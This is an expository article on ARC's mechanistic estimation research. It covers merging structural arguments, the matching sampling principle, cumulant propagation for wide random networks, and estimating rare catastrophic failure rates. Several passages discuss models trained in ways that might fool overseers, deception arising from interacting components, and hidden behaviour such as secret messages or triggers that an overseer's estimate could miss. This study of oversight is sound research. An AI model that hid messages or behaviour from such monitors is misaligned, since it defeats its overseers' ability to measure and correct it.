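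A further argument can improve the merged estimate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu used the same kind of merge in 2022 for a similar problem about routes through a network. It beat the separate estimates on many populations of networks, but did worse than the crudest estimate when a few connections had very large weights. This happened because a random selection could include the same connection twice, which violated both requirements at once, so the two corrections weren't independent. Correcting for this made the estimates much better. For permanents, the corresponding correction replaces E_ms with an estimate that excludes selections containing the same entry twice. This raises the merged estimate for the third matrix from 8 to 12, closer to 16, but moves the estimate for the first from 10.08 to 10.8, further from 10.

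These matrices are only a test of merging, because randomized algorithms can already approximate the permanent efficiently when no entry is negative. An overseer of an AI model might have one argument that a failure requires a rare kind of input, and another that it requires an internal component to misfire. A method that couldn't sensibly combine the row and column arguments would be unlikely to combine these two.

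### Whether to give up the population

Christiano and colleagues reject accuracy as a way to formalize the requirement that errors be unpredictable. Besides the two barriers, they object that any choice of population is arbitrary. They want an estimate that follows from a state of knowledge, and would use a background population only as a crutch. They have not found a replacement that satisfies them.

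The permanent example supports part of this objection. In the population we used to fit the regression weights, only one in 16 2×2 matrices has no negative entries, and only one in 2¹⁰⁰ 10×10 matrices. An estimator can therefore be accurate over the whole population and still do badly on nonnegative matrices, even though they are easy to recognize. We could fit new weights to nonnegative matrices alone, but we would have to choose a population of them, and choose another whenever we learned something else about the matrix.

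But calibration has no meaning without a population, so an overseer who gives up the population also gives up calibration. Linearity and respect for proofs make a set of estimates consistent, but consistent estimates can all be far too low. An overseer can test accuracy by computing the true answers to some problems and checking the errors, though those problems may differ from the one that matters. For estimating a model's rate of catastrophe, a known error rate on imperfectly matched problems seems more useful than consistency alone, provided the overseer doesn't mistake it for an error rate on the model in question.

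Merging is also difficult when someone has selected the arguments to produce a particular answer. Suppose Y is a sum of many terms, and an argument correctly computes all the positive terms and none of the negative ones. The resulting estimate may be far too high even though every step is valid. In the digit example, an advocate who reported only digits above 4.5 could only raise the estimate. The estimator would have to account for how the advocate chose what to report, as we found with search directions in linear systems.

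Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose that once the estimator has received a good argument, no set of further arguments, however misleading, should move its estimate far. The 2024 paper suggests a partial remedy called surprise accounting, which penalizes an argument for each computation it contains. A search for arguments would favour short explanations over long lists of selected facts. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a cherry-picked argument could still fool the estimator.

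### Is there a single subject here?

A mathematician who spent about three months at ARC came away doubting the whole idea. In the mathematician's view, ARC had joined two separate things, proofs and statistical models, and the twin primes example gave no reason to expect a formal language that covered both. The mathematician found it useful to know that simple models with independent parts often fit the primes, but saw this as no more reason to expect a theory than the fact that π is often the right answer in a trigonometry exam.

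The critic later withdrew the blanket objection because of the no-coincidence principle, for which Christiano and colleagues cite the mathematician Timothy Gowers. According to the principle, if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, it happens for a reason. Applied to circuits, this means that surprising behaviour should have an explanation in the circuit's structure.

Suppose a circuit with 20 input bits and five output bits never outputs five zeros. A random function would have this property with probability less than one in 10^14,000. The reason could be logical, for example if the circuit's last step always sets the final bit to 1. It could also be partly statistical. If the final bit depends on only three of the inputs, there are only eight cases, and a random rule would output 1 in all of them with probability 1/256. A complete account of why circuits have this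 property would need both kinds of reason, and reasons that mix them.

The critic also describes limits to this defence. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof in a given system, so some reasons cannot be found. The designer of a circuit can also use cryptography to hide the reason for its behaviour from anyone without a secret key. The critic therefore expects heuristic arguments to be of little use against deliberately hidden behaviour, such as secret messages in a model's outputs, and would prefer more work on particular systems and less on universal principles. Hidden behaviour is one of an overseer's main worries. Even if every surprising property has a reason, an estimate can only account for the reasons that someone has found.

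ARC has since moved towards particular systems. It reported that by late 2024 it was working mostly on activation modelling, which fits a probability distribution to the values inside a network and derives estimates from it. If the fitted model is a genuine probability distribution, linearity holds automatically. The difficulty is then to find a distribution rich enough to describe the network and keep it consistent from one layer to the next.

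ARC later adopted what it calls the matching sampling principle. In *Competing with sampling*, the estimator receives a network and a mechanistic explanation of it, and is judged by how well it does against random sampling. ARC's 2026 paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several families of problems, including random permanents, random #3-SAT (counting the assignments that satisfy a randomly generated list of conditions), and estimating how often a random point satisfies several linear inequalities at once. ARC's mechanistic estimates also beat sampling on wide networks with random weights.

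The count of satisfying assignments is the same quantity that made partial sums hard to merge. The new methods are consistent with the hardness theorem because they address randomly generated problems, while the theorem concerns the worst case. Random generation also brings back a population of problems over which one can measure errors, as accuracy did. The new methods apply only to problems that can be written as expectations of random products, whereas the estimator proposed in 2022 would accept arguments about any expression.

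## One hundred identical outputs: combining structure with samples

The row and column estimates of a permanent both came from the structure of the problem. An overseer usually has test results as well, and the two kinds of evidence can completely contradict each other. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an extreme example. A structural argument gives an estimate of 0 for a function's average output and no other information about the function. We then run the function on a hundred inputs, and it returns 1 every time. ARC doesn't specify the number of possible inputs, so we will assume there are 2^20, or about a million.

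If we treat the hundred inputs as typical, we estimate an average of 1. ARC instead wants its estimator to return 100/2^20, about 0.0001, using the observed value of 1 for the hundred checked inputs and the default of 0 for the other 1,048,476.

### What "mechanistic" means

ARC calls the second figure a mechanistic estimate. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the word loosely means that the estimator deduces its answer from the structure of the computation. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer of ARC gives a working definition as a rule that the estimator must never assume that behaviour it hasn't seen looks like behaviour it has seen. The rule applies to every part of a model as well as to the whole. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples, the estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general. It also may not derive a complicated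 object from the model and judge it by its average on 100 samples.

An estimator can choose at random which inputs to check, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from those inputs to the others.

Winer also describes a weaker property, where the analysis breaks the model into pieces that "can't conspire against you". A single neuron is too simple to be deceptive, but checking neurons one at a time isn't enough, because deception would arise from how they interact. So the pieces have to be simple and their contributions to the estimate uncorrelated, as far as anyone can tell.

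An explanation can extend a mechanistic estimate well beyond the checked inputs. Suppose someone shows that only the first 10 of the 20 input bits affect the output. Those bits have 1,024 possible settings, each shared by 1,024 inputs. If our hundred inputs all have different settings of those bits, we now know 102,400 outputs, and the mechanistic estimate rises from 0.0001 to about 0.1.

### Both answers from one prior

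We can get both 1 and 0.0001 from the same family of priors. ARC doesn't derive its estimate this way, so what follows is an inference. Write each output as

$$f(x) = s + e_x,$$

where s is the same for every input and eₓ is drawn independently for each one. Both are normal with mean zero, s with variance a and eₓ with variance b. This is a Gaussian process prior in which any two different outputs have covariance a.

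The hundred observed outputs have an average of 1. This average equals s plus the average of a hundred independent parts, which has variance b/100. Our best guess for s, and so for any unchecked output, is the observed average multiplied by the share of its variance that comes from s:

$$\frac{a}{a + b/100} = \frac{100a}{100a+b}.$$

The table shows three choices of a, scaled so that a + b = 1.

| Shared variance | Guess for an unchecked output | Estimate of the average | Stated standard deviation of the average |
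|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| a = b/1000 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| a = b | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The first row is ARC's answer. As b shrinks to zero, the estimate approaches 1, which is the sampling answer. In the second row, the correlation between any two outputs is only about 0.001, far too weak to notice in a few pairs, but it makes the estimate almost a thousand times larger than ARC's. If the function returns 1 everywhere, the true average is 1,000 stated standard deviations from the first row's estimate and 30 from the second's.

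When the outputs are unrelated, a = 0 gives the best estimate. ARC describes a circuit whose output depends on only 10 input bits and is otherwise effectively random. An estimator that can check only 512 of the 1,024 settings should count the outputs it finds and assign 0.5 to each of the rest. If each output is a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, this mechanistic estimate has a typical error of 0.011. Extrapolating from the same 512 settings has a typical error of 0.016, because it assumes that any chance excess of 0s or 1s in the checked half also appears in the unchecked half. But if all 1,024 outputs are 1, extrapolation correctly gives 1, while the mechanistic estimate is 0.75.

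### Should the agreement itself change the estimate?

So far we have fixed a in advance, but in practice we don't know it, and a hundred identical outputs are strong evidence about it. Suppose every output is either 1 or −1. If the outputs were independent fair coin tosses, the probability of a hundred 1s would be about one in 10^30. If we initially give a one-in-a-billion probability to some hidden structure that makes the function constant, with 1 and −1 equally likely, then by Bayes' rule hidden structure and coin tosses are about equally probable after 31 outputs of 1. After a hundred, the odds in favour of hidden structure are more than 10^20 to one. Anyone who still estimates the average at 0.0001 must have considered hidden structure practically impossible at the start.

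ARC agrees that we can infer from a hundred 1s that a reason exists, in keeping with the no-coincidence principle. But it doesn't let the estimator return 1 until someone supplies an explanation. ARC does use samples to judge explanations. If an estimator given an explanation still does worse than sampling, ARC concludes that the explanation was incomplete.

This strictness makes sense if we care about rare exceptions. A hundred 1s are almost equally probable whether a function returns 1 on every input or on all but one, so they barely change our relative confidence in the two possibilities. The exception has almost no effect on the average, but it matters a great deal if it is a catastrophe. Winer points out that gradient descent has heavily optimized a model's parameters to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us. We therefore can't dismiss a function that behaves well on all but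 a few inputs as an odd special case.

Bayes' rule seems clearly right for estimating the average itself. If the hundred inputs are random, we can conclude that the function usually returns 1 even without a prior. A function that returned 1 on less than 90% of inputs would return 1 on all hundred less than once in 37,000 experiments. ARC's rule is better understood as a restriction on one tool than as advice about what an overseer should believe.

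ARC also doesn't require the estimator to verify the explanations it receives, which loosens the restriction. Suppose a training process tries many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. Nothing in that network's structure accounts for its high average, so the explanation can only be an assertion that the network is unusual. ARC accepts such assertions if they come from watching the training process. The estimator can therefore use an unverified report of how training selected the network, even though it can't use a hundred identical outputs.

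### Even and odd numbers of prime factors

Winer illustrates mechanistic estimation with the Liouville function λ(n), which is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all numbers up to 2^30. A sampler computes λ for m random numbers, adds up the results and divides by m. The mechanistic estimator is based on the presumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that different values are unrelated, so it divides the same total by 2^30.

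We can compare the two methods on a slightly smaller range. According to the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, R. S. Lehman found in 1962 that the values of λ up to 906,180,359 add up to 1, so their true average is about one in a billion. The first hundred values add up to −2. Dividing that sum by 906,180,359 gives an estimate within four billionths of the truth, while extrapolating from the hundred values gives −0.02. Sampling λ at a hundred random numbers in the range would typically give an error of about 0.1.

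This range makes the mechanistic estimate look more accurate than it usually would, because the sum is unusually close to zero. If the values behaved like coin tosses, the sum over a range of this length would typically have a magnitude of about 30,000. The mechanistic estimate would then be off by about 0.00003, still 3,000 times less than the error from a hundred random samples. A Bayesian who was unsure about *a* would also estimate a value close to zero here, because 49 of the first hundred values are +1 and 51 are −1.

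Mathematicians have long known that the average of λ tends to zero, which is equivalent to the prime number theorem. Winer wrote that the presumption of unrelated values was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis implies that the sum of λ grows little faster than a sum of coin tosses would, which the estimate requires.

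However, the values are not independent. Borwein, Ferguson and Mossinghoff, in *Sign Changes in Sums of the Liouville Function*, define λ as the completely multiplicative function that equals −1 at every prime, so λ(2n) = −λ(n) for every n. An estimator given this fact can cancel λ(n) against λ(2n). Two-thirds of the values in any long range cancel exactly, so the estimator has to presume independence only for the remaining third, and its stated standard deviation for the average falls by a factor of √3. This is a small example of what ARC wants from an explanation.

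The Liouville function also shows how badly extrapolation can fail. The Pólya conjecture is that, for every N above 1, the sum of λ up to N is never positive. This is true for every N from 2 to 906,150,256 but fails at the next number, as M. Tanaka discovered in 1980. C. Brian Haselgrove had proved in 1958 that there are infinitely many exceptions, before anyone had found one. Similarly, ARC hopes to estimate how often a model will cause catastrophes without having seen it cause one.

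### Standard ways to use both kinds of evidence

Statisticians have several ways to combine a structural analysis with samples. One is the method of control variates. Suppose we want the average of a complicated function f, and we understand a simplified version g well enough to know its average G exactly. We run both on the same random inputs and compute

$$\bar f - c\,(\bar g - G),$$

where the bars denote sample averages. If g comes out above its known average, the sample is unrepresentative, probably in a way that affects f too, so we adjust the estimate for f. The best value of c is the covariance of f and g divided by the variance of g. With that value, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be without the correction, where ρ is the correlation between f and g. A correlation of 0.95 leaves 0.0975 of the variance, so a thousand runs do the work of about ten thousand.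 A correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter.

For failure rates, a correlation of 0.95 is hard to achieve. If f and g each fail on 1% of inputs, they must share about 95% of their failures. But a poor g does little harm, because the estimate still uses real outputs of f. An error in G is more serious, because if our value is off by 0.01, the estimate is off by 0.01c however many samples we take. The default of 0 in the hundred-outputs example is useless as a control variate, because a constant is the same for every sample and can't be used to detect an unrepresentative one.

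Prediction-powered inference works when we don't know G but g is fast enough to run on a huge number of inputs. For example, suppose the detector C is slow and a quick classifier approximates it. The classifier flags 3.0% of a million outputs. We run C on a random 2,000 of them and find that the classifier wrongly flagged 12 and missed 2. It therefore overcounts by 10 in 2,000, or 0.5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 2.5%. The standard error is 0.19 points, compared with 0.35 if we had used only the 2,000 results from C. The correction is valid even if the classifier is inaccurate, as long as we choose the 2,000 outputs at random.

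Neither method helps much with very rare failures. If f and g agree on every sampled input, the correction and its estimated error are both zero, even if f has failures on other inputs that g lacks. A test with no failures gives the same false certainty.

A third option is to replace the earlier prior's mean of 0 with the mechanistic estimate m, so that each output equals m + s + eₓ. The shared part s is now the error of the mechanistic estimate, and a is the expected square of this error. After a hundred samples, the estimate for unchecked inputs moves a fraction 100a/(100a + b) of the way from m to the observed average.

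This is the same as weighting each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by its squared standard error. The mechanistic estimate gets a weight of 1/a and the sample average gets 100/b. ARC's rule sets a to zero, which rules out any shared error, and pure sampling makes a infinite. An overseer should want a value in between, and the right one depends on how large the estimator's errors usually are.

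### When the mechanistic error is too small

Suppose the mechanistic estimate of a model's failure rate is 0.010 ± 0.002, where the second number is the standard error. A test of about a thousand inputs finds 16 failures, which gives 0.016 ± 0.004. The mechanistic estimate has half the standard error and so four times the precision. The merged estimate is

$$0.8 \times 0.010 + 0.2 \times 0.016 = 0.0112,$$

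with a standard error of 0.0018.

If the mechanistic estimator's real standard error is 0.008, four times the reported value, the correct weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the merged estimate should be 0.0148 ± 0.0036. If we trust the reported error instead, our estimate of the failure rate is about a quarter lower than the correct merge, and our stated uncertainty is half as large.

| Method | Estimate | Stated error | Actual error |
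|---|---|---|---|
| Samples alone | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Merge using the reported mechanistic error | 0.0112 | 0.0018 | 0.0064 |
| Merge using the real mechanistic error | 0.0148 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |

The faulty merge is worse than ignoring the mechanistic estimate. Its nominal 95% intervals would contain the true rate only about 41% of the time. At a failure rate of 1%, about 2,500 test runs would give an error of 0.002, and about 150 would give an error of 0.008. The merge treats the mechanistic estimate as if it were worth 2,500 runs.

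Comparing the two estimates doesn't expose the mistake. They differ by 0.006, which is only 1.3 standard errors by the reported figures. A gap of this size is almost equally likely whether the real mechanistic error is 0.002 or 0.008. To find out which it is, we would have to run the estimator on many models with known failure rates, and then argue that the new model resembles them.

More test runs reduce the damage because the samples then get more of the weight in the merged estimate. With 100,000 runs, they would get about 96% even under the reported error. But for failures too rare to appear in tests, the result depends almost entirely on the mechanistic estimate and how much we trust it.

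Precision weighting also assumes that the two errors are unrelated. If an analyst tries several explanations and keeps the one that best fits the test results, combining the estimates counts those results twice. This is a good argument for ARC's restriction. An estimator that doesn't extrapolate from samples, and whose explanation didn't come from the test results, gives a separate estimate that we can properly combine with them. A large disagreement between the two then suggests that the explanation has missed something.

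### Learning the inputs from samples

Some of the numbers an overseer needs can only come from samples. The failure rate p is an average over a distribution of inputs, and nothing in a model's weights determines how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. Winer therefore proposes to learn the input distribution from samples but analyse the model mechanistically. Winer treats the two differently because training may have shaped the model to fool us, whereas nobody has optimized the outside world to do so. This argument is less convincing for inputs that people write specifically to break a model's safeguards.

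In Winer's simplest case, the inputs are single numbers from a normal distribution with known variance and unknown mean. We use the samples to estimate the mean, then calculate the average of f over the fitted distribution. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the model fails when the input exceeds 3. The failure rate is 0.00135. If we run the model on a thousand samples and count failures, the standard error is 0.0012, nearly as large as the rate. If we instead use those samples to estimate the mean and calculate the rate from it, the standard error is about 0.00014. Counting failures would need almost 70 times as many samples to reach the same standard error.

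This gain depends on having the right family of distributions. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 1.2, the failure rate is 0.0062. The fitted calculation would still give about 0.00135 ± 0.00014, which is less than a quarter of the true rate. Counting failures would give about six in a thousand. Learning the variance as well would fix this error, but the distribution of real prompts has no short list of parameters to fit. Winer suggests that a prior over generative models might serve instead, and says that ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

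David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from 2023 to 2025, asks in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) which facts count as facts about the inputs. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training data did, and nothing inside the model can explain why the two words go together. But if we also accept "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact about the data, we have explained nothing that matters for safety.

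A researcher who had returned to ARC described ARC's current answer in a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post. ARC had previously been willing to treat some logical facts as brute regularities, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. It now wants to explain everything that is purely computational. An estimator should be able to predict how much losing a queen hurts a chess model's chances, and its prediction should be more accurate than one made by playing out games. Only facts about an unknown input distribution may come from data, and these should be as simple as possible. The fact that the model always behaves nicely wouldn't qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

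Even simple facts about inputs can be impossible to learn from a sample of practical size. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each trait appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the traits are independent, all three occur together in eight prompts per trillion. If instead one in a hundred prompts with the first trait also has the other two, the rate is two per million, which is 250,000 times higher. Even then, the sample has only a 2% chance of containing such a prompt.

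According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that nobody can do better with the same data, and that an overseer only needs as much information as the model has. If the model has learned that these traits go together, the correlation is somewhere in its weights, and a good explanation should reveal it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but doubts that it would help much in predicting ordinary misbehaviour, because a model usually has no information about how often users will trigger the misbehaviour.

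## The average output of a network with random weights

ARC's most complete result on neural networks concerns a case where the distribution of inputs is specified exactly, so an overseer doesn't have to learn it. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers, the weights are random, and the task is to estimate the network's average output from its weights without running it.

### The matching sampling principle

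ARC judges such estimates by the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that reasoning about a computation can always do at least as well as sampling it. Let M_θ be a network with parameters θ, and let x be a random input. An estimator receives θ, an explanation π of the network's structure, and a tolerance ε. The explanation may be at most a constant factor longer than θ. In its first version, the principle is that every architecture has an estimator, and every θ has an explanation, that meet three conditions at every tolerance:

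1. The estimator takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of M_θ.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ(x).
3. It is mechanistic, so it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. Averaging a hundred random runs gives a typical error of a tenth of the output's standard deviation, so at ε = 0.1 the estimator must match that accuracy in about the time a hundred runs take.

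This version has a loophole, because π could contain the average output and the estimator could copy it. ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input c, called the context. The estimator now has to estimate the average of M_θ(c, x) over x for a randomly chosen c, and condition 2 applies to the average squared error over all contexts. The explanation can depend on θ but not on c. If c has 100 bits, there are 2^100 averages, far too many to list in π, so a useful explanation has to describe how the network works.

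ARC doesn't ask for the estimator to be accurate at every context c. Since c could be a computer program that M_θ runs, that would require predicting M_θ's output on even the worst-case program, without any explanation of that program.

For random networks, ARC treats the weights as the context, so θ is empty and there is nothing for π to explain. The estimator receives random weights and, on average over those weights, has to be as accurate as sampling.

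The full principle is much stronger than this special case. Hilton, Christiano and their co-authors point out in ARC's 2026 paper on random networks that it would imply someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about chess strategy, without having the networks play.

### From one unit to a layer

The simplest network is a single rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is standard normal, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The output's standard deviation is 0.584, so 100 samples give an estimate with a standard error of 0.058. We would need over a million samples to get the third decimal place right.

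Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend this calculation to whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Each hidden layer of an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, multiplies a list of n numbers, where n is the network's width, by an n×n matrix of weights, and then applies an activation function, here ReLU, to each result. After L hidden layers, a final matrix produces the outputs. Wu and colleagues draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2/n, which keeps the typical size of the values steady from layer to layer.

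With one hidden layer, we can still find the network's average output exactly. The input to hidden unit i is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is normal, with a variance σᵢ² equal to the sum of the squared weights. The unit's average output is 0.399σᵢ, and the network's average output is a weighted sum of these averages.

The inputs to a second hidden layer are no longer normal, because they are sums of ReLU outputs. Suppose two first-layer units output ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and a second-layer unit receives the first minus the second. The difference has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.826. If we treat it as normal, the second-layer unit's average output is 0.826 × 0.399 = 0.329. The true value is 0.282, so the approximation is 17% too high. This is partly because the difference is zero whenever both x₁ and x₂ are negative, which happens a quarter of the time.

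If the second unit instead receives 50 first-layer outputs minus 50 others, scaled to give the same standard deviation, its input is much closer to normal by the central limit theorem. The same approximation is then only about 0.1% too high, and sampling would need about two million runs to reach that accuracy. The method needs wide networks because sums of more terms are closer to normal.

### Cumulant propagation

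Treating a layer's values as jointly normal means describing them by their means and covariances, which are the first- and second-order cumulants. Higher-order cumulants describe departures from normality. They follow from one rule, which is that the average of a product is a sum over all ways of dividing the variables into groups, where each grouping contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. For two variables,

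$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \kappa(X)\,\kappa(Y) + \kappa(X, Y),$$

so κ(X, Y) is the covariance. For jointly normal variables every cumulant above second order is zero. If their means are zero as well, only the groupings into pairs survive, which gives the formula of Isserlis that we used for products.

Cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022, starts with the cumulants of the input and calculates approximate cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before. The highest order tracked is K. The version with K = 2, called covariance propagation, starts with means of 0 and the identity matrix as the covariance matrix Σ, and repeats three steps:

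1. Multiply the means by the layer's weight matrix W, and replace Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step adds no error.
2. Treat each unit's input as normal, and calculate the exact mean and variance of its output.
3. For each pair of units, estimate the covariance of the outputs from the covariance of the inputs.

The means that come out of the last matrix are the estimate. The algorithm never runs the network on an input.

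Step 3 relies on a Hermite expansion, which writes the activation function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another when the input is normal. For a standard normal input, the expansion of ReLU begins

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = 0.399 + 0.5\,z + 0.199\,(z^2 - 1) + \dots$$

Stopping after any term gives the best polynomial approximation of that degree, measured by average squared error. The coefficient of the kth polynomial is aₖ/k!, where aₖ is the average of the activation function times that polynomial. For ReLU, a₁ is 0.5 and a₂ is 0.399.

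Because the polynomials are uncorrelated, the covariance of two outputs has a simple form. If the inputs Zᵢ and Zⱼ are standard normal with correlation ρ, then

$$\text{Cov}[\phi(Z_i), \phi(Z_j)] = \sum_{k \ge 1} \frac{a_k^2}{k!}\,\rho^k = 0.25\,\rho + 0.080\,\rho^2 + \dots$$

For other means and variances, each unit has its own coefficients, and the covariance of the inputs replaces ρ. Covariance propagation keeps only the first term. For K = 3 and above, Wu and colleagues prove a more general formula that also uses the third- and higher-order cumulants of the inputs.

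### Repeated indices

In a random network of width n, the correlation between two different units is typically about 1/√n, so the later terms of the covariance formula shrink quickly as the network gets wider. For the variance of a single unit, these terms don't shrink with width, because a unit's correlation with itself is always 1.

| Pair of units | Correlation of inputs | First term | Exact covariance | Share missed |
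|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different units, width 16 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0675 | 7% |
| Different units, width 256 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0159 | 2% |
| Different units, width 4,096 | 0.0156 | 0.00391 | 0.00393 | 0.5% |
| A unit with itself, any width | 1 | 0.250 | 0.341 | 27% |

An algorithm that also used the first term for variances would underestimate every variance by about 27%, and the spread of the next layer's inputs by about 14%. The errors all go in the same direction, so adding more units doesn't average them away. Covariance propagation avoids this error because step 2 calculates each variance directly, as the average of the squared output minus the square of the average.

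Higher orders have the same problem whenever a unit appears more than once in a cumulant. Wu and colleagues solve it by expanding powers of the activation function, such as ReLU squared, as well as the function itself. They call the resulting quantities power cumulants.

When K is odd, the method needs a second correction because some cumulants of order K + 1 are too large to ignore. These are the cumulants in which every unit appears an even number of times. For K = 1, they are the variances. Wu and colleagues track a single sum of these cumulants, which for K = 1 is equivalent to tracking the layer's average variance. When they removed both corrections, the error stopped shrinking with width, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

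### Running time

Wu and colleagues show that, with both corrections, tracking cumulants up to order K leaves a mean squared error of order 1/n^K. Sampling needs about n^K runs to do as well, and each run takes about n² operations, for a total of about n^(K+2). The basic form of cumulant propagation takes about n^(K+1) operations, most of them in multiplying the cumulants by the weights. When K is at least 3, a factorized form stores the highest-order cumulants more compactly, which reduces the total to about n^K operations.

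The proved advantage is smaller than these figures suggest, because K has to be a whole number. Someone who needs an error slightly below 1/n² has to use K = 3, which takes more time. The theorems account for this. The first is that the basic form achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. The second is that for errors of order 1/n² or smaller, the factorized form takes time of order n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n.

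Both theorems hold the depth fixed and let the width grow without limit. They bound the squared error averaged over random weights, and they require ε to shrink no faster than some power of 1/n. They also assume polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe more work would remove this restriction. The constants hidden in "of order" could be large, so the theorems don't guarantee an advantage at any particular width.

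### Experiments at width 256

Wu and colleagues therefore tested the algorithms on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. For each setting, they used five random networks and estimated the true averages with about 17 billion samples. They measured computation in arithmetic operations. By their count, covariance propagation at width 256 takes about as many operations as 900 runs of the network.

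With 2 hidden layers, the factorized versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000, meaning they had about a thousandth of the error for the same computation, or needed about a thousandth of the computation for the same error. With 4 hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With 8 hidden layers, the algorithms began to do worse than sampling at K = 4, the highest order tried. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spaces the sample points more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Networks with two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, gave similar results.

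In narrow networks, especially deep ones, raising K to track more cumulants can make the estimate worse, just as adding terms to a series makes an approximation worse if the terms are growing.

The advantage is also smaller in practice than in the operation counts. The counts assume efficient code for symmetric arrays, but Wu and colleagues didn't write such code. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often do worse than sampling when compared by actual running time, though they still did better with 2 hidden layers.

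Depth is a more basic limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, and their measurements roughly follow this pattern in deeper networks. If the error grows at this rate, going from 2 hidden layers to 8 would multiply it by 64 at K = 3 and by 256 at K = 4. The relative error of sampling doesn't depend on depth.

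In late May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to outsiders through a public contest. ARC acknowledged in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods break down as depth grows, but it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The first phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organisers switched to networks of width 1,024 with 16 layers to make cumulant methods more competitive.

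*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contest participant's survey of the first phase written with help from a language model, describes a team that redesigned how cumulant propagation handles fourth-order cumulants and cut the error of the factorized K = 4 method by 48%. The redesigned method's error was still about eight times that of a sampling method with carefully placed points. The comparison is a little unfair, because the redesigned method used only about half a billion operations per network out of a budget of 272 billion. But a sampling method can use the rest of the budget for more points, while going to higher orders doesn't make a cumulant method competitive at this depth.

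The two approaches can also be combined. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a second-phase entry that gives a weight of 0.75 to a form of covariance propagation and 0.25 to sampling, and reports a lower error than with either alone. If the two errors are unrelated, precision weighting would choose these weights when the propagation's squared error is a third of the sampling's. Entrants in this contest could measure both errors on as many random networks as they liked, but an overseer with one deployed model couldn't do this.

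### Rare events

To test their algorithm on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then a probability, like the overseer's p. They used networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers before the threshold, and set K to 3. The algorithm used about as much computation as N = 5,695 samples.

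At a probability of 1/(100N), or about two in a million, sampling with the same amount of computation as cumulant propagation finds a case in only 1% of experiments, and the estimate is then about 100 times too high. Its typical relative error is therefore about 1,000%, ten times that of always guessing zero. Cumulant propagation had a typical relative error below 30%. It beat every alternative tested until the probability fell to nearly a ten-thousandth of 1/N, or about two in a hundred million. At low enough probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

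One alternative estimated the mean and variance of the threshold's input from samples, then assumed a normal distribution. Such extrapolation is very sensitive to small errors. If the input has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6, the threshold is five standard deviations away and the probability of crossing it is about 3 in 10 million. If the standard deviation is 5% larger, the probability more than triples. Wu and colleagues found that most of this method's error came from ignoring departures from the normal shape. A version that also estimated the third cumulant from samples did better, but not as well as calculating the cumulants from the weights.

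This is encouraging evidence that an estimator can assign a probability to an event without any examples of it. But the event was of an ordinary kind for these networks, in which many small random contributions happen to add up to a large total. We can't tell from this result how well the method would work on a failure that depends on a specific mechanism, such as a response to a secret phrase.

### Training on the estimate

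ARC wants to use such estimates in training, and Wu and colleagues tried this on a small distillation problem, in which one network learns to imitate another. The teacher was a random network with 4 hidden layers of width 16, and the student had 4 hidden layers of width 8. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs. To estimate it without samples, they treated the two networks as one larger network that receives the same input twice, and ran covariance propagation on the combination. For outputs A and B, the loss follows from the means and covariances:

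$$\mathbb{E}[(A-B)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[A]-\mathbb{E}[B])^2 + \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B).$$

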